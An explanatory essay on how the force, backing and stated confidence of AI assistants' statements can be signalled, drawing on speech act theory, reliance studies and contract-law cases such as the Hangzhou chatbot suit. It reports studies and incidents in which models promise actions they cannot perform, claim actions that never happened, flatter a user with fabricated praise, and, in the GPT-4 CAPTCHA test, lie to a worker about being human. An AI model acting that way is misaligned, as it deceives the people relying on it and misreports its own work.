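# Signalling how authoritative an AI's statement is meant to be

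## Four kinds of statement and what a listener needs to know about each

AI assistants answer people in ordinary language, and most run on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Shops, airlines and ministries use assistants for work that clerks and call centres used to do, much of which is telling the public what the rules are and what the organisation will do for them. A clerk's manner and job title help people judge how far to rely on an answer. An assistant tends to give every answer in the same tone, and misjudging how far to rely on one can cost money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of a fare rule.

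Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's AI assistant whether she can still return a sofa after 40 days, and it gives her four answers. "We will take the sofa back" is a promise. "Our returns policy allows 45 days" reports a rule the shop has adopted. "The warehouse will probably accept it without the packaging" is a guess, and "You could telephone the store before you hire a van" is a suggestion. She may take all four to mean simply that the return is fine. But she can hold the shop to the promise if the shop stands behind it, and she can look up the policy. She should rely less on the guess, and she can ignore the suggestion.

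### Force, backing and stated confidence

To use any of these answers well, she needs to know its force, backing and stated confidence. Force is what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising, asserting, guessing or suggesting. Backing is the person or organisation, if any, that is accountable for the statement. Stated confidence is how likely the speaker says the statement is to be true, using a word like "probably" or a number.

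A statement's force, the speaker's authority to make it and the confidence it expresses usually go together in everyday life. A manager who makes a promise, for example, is usually entitled to make it and fairly sure of keeping it. But each can easily change without the others. If a shop says "You'll have your refund by Friday" as a promise, it is obliged to pay by then. If it says the same words with the same certainty as a forecast, only the force changes: the shop has no such obligation and is merely wrong if the money doesn't arrive. If a general-purpose assistant with no tie to the shop tells a customer that returns stay open for 45 days, it makes the same assertion as the shop would, with the same confidence, but nobody at the shop is responsible for it. Confidence can also change alone, as when the shop's assistant forecasts that the warehouse will "certainly" or "probably" accept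 the sofa.

A promise can be binding even if it is unlikely to be kept. For example, a shop a week from bankruptcy can bind itself to a refund that it will probably never pay. A statement can also be almost certain without binding anyone, as when an assistant mentions that it will be dark by midnight.

A chatbot can make a promise that it has no way to keep. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 293 requests such as "remind me tomorrow". A model can meet such a request only if its deployer, the organisation that offers the assistant to users, has provided a scheduling tool. Without one, the assistant will not run again until the user writes. Four small models that anyone can download, given no tools and no information about what the system could do, failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% they promised something that the system could not do, and in 8.7%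 they reported an action that had never happened. The automatic checker flagged too many replies, but correcting for its false alarms still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was also the judge and marked only 4.4% of its own replies as failures, mostly because it declined or explained what the user could do instead.

An assistant that is able to keep a promise may still fail to keep it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, scripted workplace chats in which an assistant had promised one colleague to do something once a condition was met. The assistant owes the promise to that colleague, so another team member cannot cancel it just because they outrank her. When given no policy on who may cancel, six models failed to keep promises that nobody had cancelled, at rates between 8% and 64% of runs. Some of these failures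 came from a single task whose request left out the text to post, so some models asked for the text instead of posting. Even so, a promise from these models was weak evidence that they would do what they had promised.

### The act and its conditions

The idea that speaking is a way of acting owes most to J. L. Austin, whose *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) separated three things a speaker does with one utterance. The *locutionary act* is uttering certain words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in uttering them, and the *perlocutionary act* is what the speaker brings about by uttering them. When the shop's assistant says "We will take the sofa back", the locutionary act is uttering that sentence, with "the sofa" referring to the customer's sofa. The illocutionary act is promising. The perlocutionary act is relieving the customer, and perhaps getting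 her to hire a van. As a rough test for telling the last two apart, a speaker can promise or warn by saying "I promise that" or "I warn you that", but can't convince anyone by saying "I convince you that".

According to *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024), philosophers widely accept the distinction between act and effect, but many have rejected the one between words and act because of objections by Austin's student John Searle. The sofa example relies on the distinction between act and effect. A customer can feel reassured by something that was never a promise, so her reassurance is no evidence that the shop made one. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, argue that the same three dimensions apply to the output of language systems, and use them to separate what a system does from the harm that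 follows.

Words alone don't determine a statement's force. *Speech Acts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. Listeners rely on context and intonation to tell which. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that the languages engineers designed for messages between software agents make the force explicit, with a label such as "tell" or "achieve" on each message. An assistant's ordinary prose has no such label, and in a chat window it has no intonation either.

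Austin also asked what has to go right for an act like promising or naming to come off, and listed six conditions:

- There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect.
- The people and circumstances must be the right ones for it.
- The participants must carry it out correctly.
- They must carry it out completely.
- Where the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, they must have them.
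- They must afterwards behave accordingly.

A breach of any of the first four is a *misfire*, and the act is void. Austin imagines a man who smashes the bottle on a ship and announces a name, though nobody chose him to name it. The ship remains unnamed. A breach of either of the last two is an *abuse*, which doesn't void the act. A person who says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise has still promised.

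If the shop never authorised its assistant to accept returns, "We will take the sofa back" seems like the act of Austin's man with the bottle, who names a ship without the authority to do so. On Austin's account, the customer may then have no promise at all. If the shop did authorise the assistant but doesn't collect the sofa, it is breaking a promise. The customer sees the same message in both cases. Austin adds that a promise normally requires the other party to hear it and understand it as a promise, so an act can fail simply because nobody made its force clear.

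### Where the four answers belong

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, thought Austin's groupings unsystematic and sorted acts chiefly by their point. He also emphasized what he called direction of fit, which he explained with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything the man buys. Both end up with the same list. The detective can correct a mistake by editing his list, because it is supposed to match what the man bought. The shopper can't fix a wrong purchase that way, because his purchases were supposed to match the list. An assertion is like the detective's list in that it is supposed to match the world, whereas a promise is like the shopper's list in that the speaker is supposed to act to match it.

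Searle arrived at five classes. *Representatives* commit the speaker to something being true. *Directives* are attempts to get the hearer to do something, and *commissives* commit the speaker to doing something. *Expressives*, such as thanks and apologies, convey an attitude. *Declarations* make something true by being said, as when an employer says "You're fired".

| Answer | Class in Searle | Who answers for it | Stated confidence |
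|---|---|---|---|
| "We will take the sofa back" | Commissive | The shop, if it gave the assistant that power | High: no hedge |
| "Our returns policy allows 45 days" | Representative | The shop adopted the policy; the report itself may be wrong | High: no hedge |
| "The warehouse will probably accept it without the packaging" | Representative, weakly held | Unclear | Moderate: "probably" |
| "You could telephone the store before you hire a van" | Directive, very mild | Nobody has undertaken anything | None: it makes no claim that could be true or false |

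The policy report and the guess fall into the same class, since each is true or false, but they differ in how strongly the speaker commits to the claim. Searle illustrates this with two speakers who both call Bill a thief, one solemnly swearing to it and the other only guessing. *Speech Acts* offers a practical test. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion but an odd one to a conjecture. The customer can ask it about the 45 days and expect a link to the policy, but if she asks it about the warehouse, she has mistaken a guess for a report.

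Declarations matter here, although none of the four answers is one. The shop's management can make a 45-day rule by declaring it, but the assistant only reports the rule, and its report can be false. "Your return is approved" is harder to classify, because it changes the order's status immediately only if the speaker is an employee with the right authority. Searle stresses that almost all declarations depend on an institution and on the speaker's place within it.

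Promises, policies, guesses and suggestions differ in several ways, not just in how authoritative they are. Searle warned against placing them on a single scale, and regretted the word "force" because it suggests one where there are "several distinct criss-crossing continua". He lists at least twelve dimensions, with strength and the speaker's status as separate entries. A hesitant promise from a solvent shop may be worth more to the customer than a stranger's confident report of the shop's policy.

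### When to act on an answer

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The two differ, since people sometimes follow advice from a system they have doubts about. Appropriate reliance means acting on statements that deserve it and not on others. Researchers usually judge this by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also considers what people thought before they saw the advice, so over-reliance means giving up a right answer for a wrong one.

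People can do better on such a measure without judging advice any better. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. They were no better at telling good advice from bad with the second version, and did the right thing in about 67% of trials instead of about 62% only because they followed the AI's advice more often and it was usually right.

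These measures also judge a decision by how the advice turned out, which the customer can't know in advance. What she can do is weigh the chances against the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the statement is true, *G* her gain from acting on it if it is, *L* her loss if it is not, and *C* the compensation that she could recover in that case. She should act if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *C*)

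The left side is her expected gain, and the right side is her expected loss after compensation. If *C* is no larger than *L*, this means acting when *p* is greater than (*L* − *C*) / (*G* + *L* − *C*).

Suppose buying a replacement sofa before a sale ends tonight would save her 100 euros. If the shop then refuses to take back the old sofa, she has two, and getting rid of one will cost her 300. So *G* is 100 and *L* is 300. If nobody compensates her, she should buy only if the chance that the shop takes the old sofa back is above 300/400, or 75%. If she could recover 200, the threshold would fall to 100/200, or 50%. If she could recover the full 300, it would fall to zero, so any chance would be enough.

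Even if an assistant that says "I'm 60% sure" is right 60% of the time when it says so, a customer still needs to know who is responsible if the statement is false. At 60%, she should buy the new sofa if the shop would owe her 200 for a false statement, but not if nobody would owe her anything. Relying on a statement that later proves false can therefore be sensible when somebody has accepted responsibility for it.

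For a promise, *p* is the chance that the shop keeps it, and for a suggestion it is the chance that following it helps. *C* is what she can expect to get, which may be less than what the shop owes. A claim for 300 with a two-in-three chance of payment is worth 200, and a claim against the bankrupt shop is worth close to nothing. The rule also treats a euro lost as equal to a euro gained, so the threshold should be higher for someone who can't afford to lose 300. Where a wrong answer could damage her health, there may be no payment that makes up for the loss, so backing can't lower the threshold much.

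### Why the tone gives so little away

An assistant's answer comes from a model that generates text piece by piece, working from a single body of text that usually contains the deployer's instructions, any documents a search has retrieved (such as the returns policy) and the conversation so far. The model fills in whatever these leave open from patterns learned in training. The 45 days may come straight from the policy document, while the remark about the warehouse may be based only on how warehouses generally operate, and the promise only on how shop staff tend to write. The model produces all three by the same process and in the same fluent prose.

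*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that when developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, they reward courtesy to the user over having grounds for a claim. Its example is a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. Phrasing this as an assertion invites the user to rely on it, though the model has no grounds for it. The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

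A statement's force and backing depend on facts about the deployment that the model often lacks. Tang and colleagues observe that deployers typically give a model a list of its tools but almost never tell it whether it will run again after the conversation. Adding a short paragraph with this information reduced the small models' failure rate without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%. The same paragraph made no difference when a scheduler was available, so missing information explains only some of the failures. If a shop doesn't state in its instructions who may accept a return, the model has to improvise that too.

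A model does have some internal information about how confident to be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the confidence stated by seven frontier models was uninformative, and cites evidence that signals inside models separate right answers from wrong ones much better. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if in a sense of their own, so that "perhaps" always goes with the same level of internal confidence. They estimated confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the original, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. Different hedges went with similar levels of confidence, and the level behind each hedge shifted with the subject. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind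 a hedge on one set of questions predicted its confidence on similar questions to within 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error grew to 0.26 on a different set. Much of the apparent order among hedges came from the difference between using a hedge and using none.

Developers can improve this through training. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for stating confidence that matched the consistency of their answers, and for correctly judging how well they had done so. The match improved across ten tasks without a loss of accuracy. But this kind of training works only on *p*. Whether the shop will honour "We will take the sofa back" depends on what the shop has authorised, which a model cannot find out by examining its own uncertainty.

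## Whether an AI can assert or promise, and whose statement it is

Philosophers disagree about whose statement it is when a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that she has 45 days to return a sofa. Some attribute it to the assistant, some to the shop and some to nobody. If the real limit is 30 days, the answer affects whom she can blame.

The dispute is mainly about whether an AI can assert or promise anything, rather than whether its sentences have meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and can be true or false, even if the chatbot has no mind and intends nothing by them. Their opponents think words have meaning only when someone uses them intending to communicate. Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, and a chatbot's "You have 45 days" is false when the limit is 30, the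 chatbot may not have asserted it, since novels and grammar exercises also contain false sentences that nobody asserts.

### What it takes to assert something

Philosophers have several accounts of what turns a sentence into an assertion, and each would require something different of an assistant.

| Account | What makes an utterance an assertion | What an assistant would need |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | A rule applies to it, such as "assert only what you know" | To be the kind of thing the rule applies to |
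| Commitment | The speaker takes responsibility for its truth | To be able to defend it, withdraw it and answer for it |
| Belief | It expresses a belief, sincerely or not | Beliefs, or states enough like them |
| Intention | The speaker means the hearer to believe it, partly by recognising that very intention | Intentions about the hearer's mind |

Those who define assertion by a norm disagree about which one. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) lists rules that require truth, warrant, knowledge, or a belief that one knows. People often assert things they don't know, so breaking the rule doesn't stop an utterance from being an assertion. Whether an AI assistant can assert therefore depends on whether the rule applies to it, in the way that the rules of chess apply to a player who makes an illegal move but not to a cat that knocks over a bishop.

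According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, one influential view is that asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. In a version by the philosopher John MacFarlane, quoted by Cappelen and Dever, the speaker commits to withdrawing the claim if someone shows it to be untrue. Assistants readily withdraw claims within a conversation. But an assistant that apologises to one customer for saying 45 days may say it again to the next, because nothing carries over between conversations unless the shop has arranged it.

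The belief account requires only that speakers be capable of belief, not that they believe what they assert, because liars assert things too. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite evidence that models have something like this capacity. Marks and Tegmark studied two models from the LLaMA family and found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude only that such states are "somewhat belief-like".

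The intention account, from the philosopher Paul Grice, has the strictest requirements. Williams and Bayne note that they may be too strict even for ordinary adult conversation, in which people often manage without reasoning about each other's minds.

### Do assistants assert?

The argument that AI assistants can assert things begins with what they are for. A raw language model only continues text plausibly, but developers train it further, and people keep using the result because it is informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of its function. Assistants also seem to do different things with words. A false statement about refunds is acceptable in a short story the user asked for, but it is an error in an answer to a customer's question. This difference makes sense only if the answer presents something as a fact. Assistants also behave much as people do when they assert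 things, in that they defend their claims, give reasons and take claims back. Williams and Bayne, who make these points, think they are a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously but don't prove that it happens.

The best-known argument that language models perform no speech acts is that speech acts are actions, actions require intentions, and language models have no intentions. Williams and Bayne cite Reto Gubelmann among those who deny for this reason that chatbots make assertions. They illustrate the point with ants that happen to trace a true sentence about Chad in the sand but aren't telling anyone anything.

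The premise about models is the easiest to attack. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In private reasoning prompted by its testers, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A human had set the overall goal, but the plan to mislead the worker emerged along the way. That plan looks at least somewhat like an intention to communicate.

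*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Gubelmann with a different argument. It argues that models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds means having a causal theory of them, and that speech acts require such an understanding. The first premise is an empirical claim about what models can learn, and later models could falsify it.

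An objection based on accountability would be harder to overcome by improving the model. According to Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion*, something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it talks to can sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that sanctioning a speaker requires that hearers keep track of its credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots may meet the first two of these three conditions, since people notice how reliable they are and developers train them on people's ratings. But losing credibility isn't bad for something that has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn give the example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. Users don't punish the thermometer by pressing the button, even though it responds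 to their complaints.

Cappelen and Dever suspect that requirements like these describe human beings rather than assertion. They predict that current theories will prove "parochial", and that a theory without the specifically human parts would fit machines and also improve our understanding of people. They don't develop one, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to build the wider theory and show that it is better than the existing ones. Even if someone did, the customer would be no better off, because the assistant would still have no money for a refund.

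Williams and Bayne think assertion comes in degrees. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today, she may say "zoo!" She only partly understands her words, has a limited grasp of what her parent knows, and has no reputation to lose, but she is clearly doing more than making noise. They call this *proto-assertion* and think chatbots do it too, though with different strengths. For example, a chatbot may understand many concepts better than a young child does. On this view, the objections show that chatbots meet only some of the requirements for assertion, or meet them only partly.

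Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, hold that asserting and promising are all-or-nothing. Williams and Bayne disagree, and they seem right about the abilities involved, which children acquire gradually. But degrees of ability don't settle responsibility, because a customer who learns that an assistant proto-asserted the 45 days still doesn't know whether anyone will honour them.

### Speaking for the shop

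Perhaps the assistant's statements are assertions, but they belong to the shop. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her out for flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. The reasoning is that someone must answer for an assertion, and a machine can't but the organisation it speaks for can, so the assertion belongs to the organisation.

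Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no clear principal, someone on whose behalf it speaks. An algorithm composes each reply, and no human sees it before the user does. The shop's assistant is an easier case. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses what the system says. A shop could endorse its assistant's statements in the same way. Williams and Bayne concede that defenders of the spokesperson view may be happy to limit it to such cases.

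They raise another objection that applies even to the shop. A spokesperson who reads out a script is only a conduit, and an assistant composes far too much of what it says to be one. A spokesperson with more freedom makes their own assertions about what the principal thinks. To do the same, an assistant would need the understanding, beliefs and accountability that the spokesperson view was meant to make unnecessary.

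A defender can answer that the view is about responsibility rather than mental abilities. A shop accepts in advance whatever total its tills print, and it could do the same for whatever its AI assistant says about returns. Whether it has done so depends on the shop, however clever the assistant is.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this still leaves something out. Assertions and promises create obligations to a particular person. Someone who tells a friend the wrong opening hours owes an apology to that friend and nothing to the rest of society. Löhr imagines a future "Alexa 2.0" that keeps learning after it is sold. It fails to turn the oven on at six, and dinner is cold. The owner can't complain that the product is defective, because the manual warned that it would make mistakes while it learned. Nobody at Amazon made the mistake or could have predicted it.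 Löhr concludes that nobody owes the owner what a speaker would owe, and calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible for orders people place through Alexa. If a customer orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. A statement about returns is closer to the chocolate order than to the oven case, because it concerns what the shop itself will do. If the same assistant gets the weather wrong, the gap Löhr describes is more plausible.

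### Playing along

Mallory (2023) argues that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe. They treat the chatbot as a character who can assert things, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine, but nobody literally asserts anything. People also act on what chatbots tell them, so Mallory has to explain how a claim made in make-believe can inform them about the real world. He answers that people can learn from a chatbot without it asserting anything, as they do from measuring devices and scientific models.

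Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot is no different in kind from a calculator, only a better prop. Mallory could reply that two machines can work very differently without either being a speaker. A climate simulation is far more sophisticated than a slide rule, for example, but neither asserts anything. Williams and Bayne also worry that if every scientific model is a fiction in this sense, calling a chatbot's assertions fictional no longer means much.

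The comparison with instruments suits facts better than commitments. A customer can treat "45 days" like a reading on a gauge and ask how often such readings are right. But "We will take the sofa back" isn't a reading of anything, and it is worth something outside the game only if someone there has undertaken to collect the sofa.

### Promising

*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports that some philosophers think models may be able to assert but not perform other speech acts. An assertion can be useful just by being reliable. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that the attitudes behind an assertion may make no difference to how hearers gain knowledge from it, and offers the term "quasi-assertion" for anyone who objects to calling a machine's output an assertion. A quasi-promise would be much less useful, because a promise gives the hearer a claim against someone,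 who must be able to do what was promised and take the blame if it doesn't happen.

An assistant can sometimes do what it says it will do, such as booking the van if it has access to the shop's order system. But it can't pay damages, and there may be nothing it minds losing. Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise. Löhr says philosophers must then either extend responsibility to chatbots or admit they have no language for what chatbots do. Those don't seem to be the only options, since philosophers can already call an assistant's "promise" a misfire in Austin's sense.

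Saying that promising comes in degrees doesn't help much. The assistant's abilities may be partial, but the customer still needs to know whether the shop owes her a refund. Courts have already had to settle such questions. A court in Hangzhou held that an AI cannot express legal intent, while one in Munich described an AI's output as "the defendant's own statements". These positions are compatible, because a company can be responsible for words that its AI could not have intended.

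### Official acts

Official acts, like Searle's declarations, depend on the speaker's office, not just on understanding the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives examples from Austin's classification, such as a judge's verdict or an appointment. A law professor may understand a sentence of five years' imprisonment better than the judge does, but can't impose one.

This suggests that whether a machine's words have an effect depends mainly on the institution's rules, not on whether the machine understands what it says. If the shop's rules treat a return as approved once the assistant has said so and recorded it, then "Your return is approved" changes the order's status, even if the assistant asserts nothing. The traffic fines in Green and Michel's example would work the same way, with the authority coming from the police department.

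However, an assistant can't give itself that authority. "I am authorised to approve returns" is at most an assertion, and if that assertion is false, saying it more firmly won't make the approval valid.

### Four hard cases

When a shop's assistant says "I promise you'll get your refund", it names itself as the one promising, although it can't pay the refund. On the spokesperson view, "I" can stand for the shop, provided the shop has given the assistant the power to commit it. On the fiction view, the promise exists only within the make-believe. On the view that chatbots assert things, the sentence may still contain a forecast that the refund will come. The customer could use that forecast, but it gives her much less than the promise she thinks she has.

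**It quotes the policy word for word.** The picture of the assistant as a conduit works best here, since the assistant only passes on the shop's words. But the assistant still chooses what to quote. If it quotes the sentence about 45 days and leaves out the next one, which excludes clearance sofas, it misleads the customer even though every word is the shop's. Accurately quoting last year's policy also misleads the customer. So the shop may stand behind every word of a quotation without endorsing the answer the customer takes from it.

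**The AI invents a policy**, so it has no script to pass on. Stone and Stojnić discuss a similar case, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading every word, and praised lines she had never written. They argue that people can fault such answers for fabrication only because the words have their ordinary meaning.

An AI can make a false statement without anyone having lied. Despite its title, *The Polite Liar* denies that the model is a deceiver with intentions. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. On this account, a model trained to please is structurally indifferent to the truth. If a shop's AI assistant makes up a 90-day rule, the shop hasn't lied either, since nobody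 there knew of the claim. On the spokesperson view, the shop can still be responsible, but only if it endorsed its assistant's answers in general and not just the accurate ones. Customers would have good reason to want such a general endorsement, which the shop would have good reason to resist giving.

**The AI plays a character.** Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speakers know doesn't directly express the speaker's own views, like a line in a role-play or an argument in a persuasive essay the user requested. (Austin used "performative" differently, for utterances that perform an act, such as christening a ship.) The constitution's honesty norms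 apply only to sincere assertions.

If a customer asks for a comic scene in which a shop clerk promises a refund, the clerk's promise is performative and the shop owes nothing. A shop assistant with a human-sounding name and a chatty personality is also a character, but its answer "You have 45 days" is sincere, because the customer asked a real question and has no reason to think the answer is part of an act. The constitution permits such personas, giving "Aria from TechCorp" as an example, but doesn't let deployers instruct Claude to give users false information that could deceive them. A deployer can't make an answer performative unless the user also knows that it is.

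The definitions assume that Claude has first-person views to express, which is one of the points philosophers dispute. But when the distinction is used to decide how to mark a statement, it depends mostly on what the user has grounds to believe about the exchange, which is easier to establish than what a model believes.

### What the dispute changes for marks

People rarely settle whether an AI can assert or promise, or whose statement it is, before they act on what it says. Stone and Stojnić give the example of the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days and enrolled one of them in a camp it had suggested. He needed the camp to exist and to have a place, and it made no difference to him whether GPT-5 had asserted anything. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that the wider debate conflates separate dimensions of meaning and agency.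 Separating them is also useful for marks that show how authoritative an AI's statement is meant to be.

A mark of stated confidence is useful on all of these views, because a customer can find out how often an assistant's "probably" turns out right without deciding whether the assistant believes anything. A mark of force needs more care. If the shop labels a message "This is a promise" without saying whose promise it is, the label may only strengthen a false impression. "The shop will collect your sofa" would be clearer than "I promise", and the assistant should say it only when the shop has agreed to honour it.

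The dispute matters most when deciding who backs a statement. If the assistant can't answer for its statements, some person or organisation has to, and the customer needs to know which statements they back. Those statements need marking, because she will tend to take unmarked ones at face value. The shop can't leave the marking entirely to the model, since a model that invents a 90-day rule can just as easily label it "official policy". The mark is more reliable if it comes from something the model can't make up, such as the shop's record of the policy or of an approved return.

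## Binding statements and when a machine's promise must be kept

A binding statement is one that a court can hold its maker to, so someone must perform it or pay if it isn't honoured. A judge has to decide whether a shop owes a customer the refund its assistant offered, even if philosophers leave open whether an assistant can promise anything. That decision rests mainly on contract law, which varies between countries. This section mostly describes the rules of the common law, the tradition shared by England, the United States, Singapore and most of Canada.

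### Offer, acceptance and outward intention

A contract usually begins with an offer, a definite proposal whose maker appears willing to be committed as soon as the other side agrees. Acceptance is agreement to those terms. Common-law courts also look for *consideration*, something that each side gives or promises in exchange. If a shop's AI assistant writes "We will take the sofa back and refund you 600 euros" and the customer answers "Yes, please", all three seem to be present, because she is exchanging the sofa for the refund. If the assistant promises her a 50-euro voucher as an apology, she gives nothing for it, and a court would usually treat the promise as a gift that she can't enforce.

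The parties must also intend to be bound, but courts judge this by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. In the American case Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a farmer who had been drinking wrote out a sale of his land for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill. He later said he had been joking. Virginia's highest court made him sell, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

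Under this outward test, assistants pose an easier problem for courts than for philosophers. A judge only has to decide what the assistant's message, in the shop's chat window, would lead a sensible customer to believe about the shop, not whether the assistant intended anything.

### Authority to bind someone else

When an employee agrees to a deal, the employer may object that the employee had no authority to make it. Courts then distinguish two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the employer has allowed the employee to do. Apparent authority is what the employer has led outsiders to believe the employee may do, and it can bind the employer even to a deal the employer had privately forbidden. The appearance has to come from the employer, so an employee can't create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorized.

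Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, applies both ideas to chatbots. A shop gives its chatbot the shop's branding and an official customer-service role, and a customer cannot check whether the shop authorised an answer when she relies on it. But the shop chose the chatbot and can monitor it. Hinojosa concludes that the shop should bear the cost of unauthorised promises. The argument works well for a promise to accept a return a few days late, which customers know shops often do. It is weaker for a promise so strange that the customer ought to question it.

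In law, an agent is a person, and American restatements of agency law treat computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. A court could therefore skip the question of whether the assistant had authority and treat its message as the shop's own, like an automatic email. The two approaches differ little in practice, since both depend on what a reasonable customer would think the shop had committed to.

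### Promises that are not contracts

Under the American doctrine of *promissory estoppel*, a court can enforce a promise that isn't a contract if the maker should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and injustice would otherwise follow. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that her 50-euro voucher is waiting at the store, and she spends 15 euros on a taxi to fetch it. A court might award her the voucher, or only the fare. English courts use the doctrine more narrowly, mostly to stop people going back on a promise not to enforce their rights.

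If the customer has a contract for the sofa's return, she can claim the whole refund, while a claim based on reliance may bring only what she spent relying on the promise. Like Air Canada's passenger, she may also have a claim for negligent misrepresentation if the assistant carelessly misstated a fact.

### The Hangzhou case

In March 2025 a man surnamed Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot that a Chinese technology company had built on its own language model. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that he was asking on behalf of a sibling. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and told him, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400). After Liang showed it the admissions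 information from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

He did, claiming 9,999 yuan, and lost. The court dismissed the case in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026), a report for China's *People's Court Daily*, gives the court's four reasons for holding that the promise did not bind the company. An AI has no legal personality, so it can't make a binding declaration itself or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions. Social attitudes and business customs did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated "promise". And nothing showed that the company had ever indicated it would be bound by the model's output.

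Liang also argued that the false information had harmed him. The court refused to classify the chatbot as a product, a classification that would have made the company liable without fault. It reasoned that the service had no specific purpose to test its quality against, that its information was not normally highly dangerous, and that the company could not adequately foresee or control its answers. It also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry. Liang therefore had to show fault, and the court found none. The company had displayed warnings about errors and had used common techniques for improving accuracy, such as having the model retrieve documents before answering.

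Finally, Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim, but he gave no evidence of either. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected his decisions.

These grounds would help a furniture shop much less if its own assistant had agreed to take back a sofa. The assistant would still lack legal personality, but that would show only that the assistant did not make the promise. The customer would argue that the shop made it through the assistant.

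The lack of authorisation is the ground most likely to fail. The company in Hangzhou offered answers on any subject, and its service did not include paying out on lost bets. A shop that puts an assistant on its returns page has chosen it to tell customers about returns, and a shop that also connects it to the order system has let it arrange them. Relying on the assistant is also more reasonable there, because shops often accept returns, whereas few people expect a software company to bet 100,000 yuan on where a campus is. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the court based this finding on the specific circumstances of the case. A court could therefore reach a different result where a company does use an assistant to convey its decisions.

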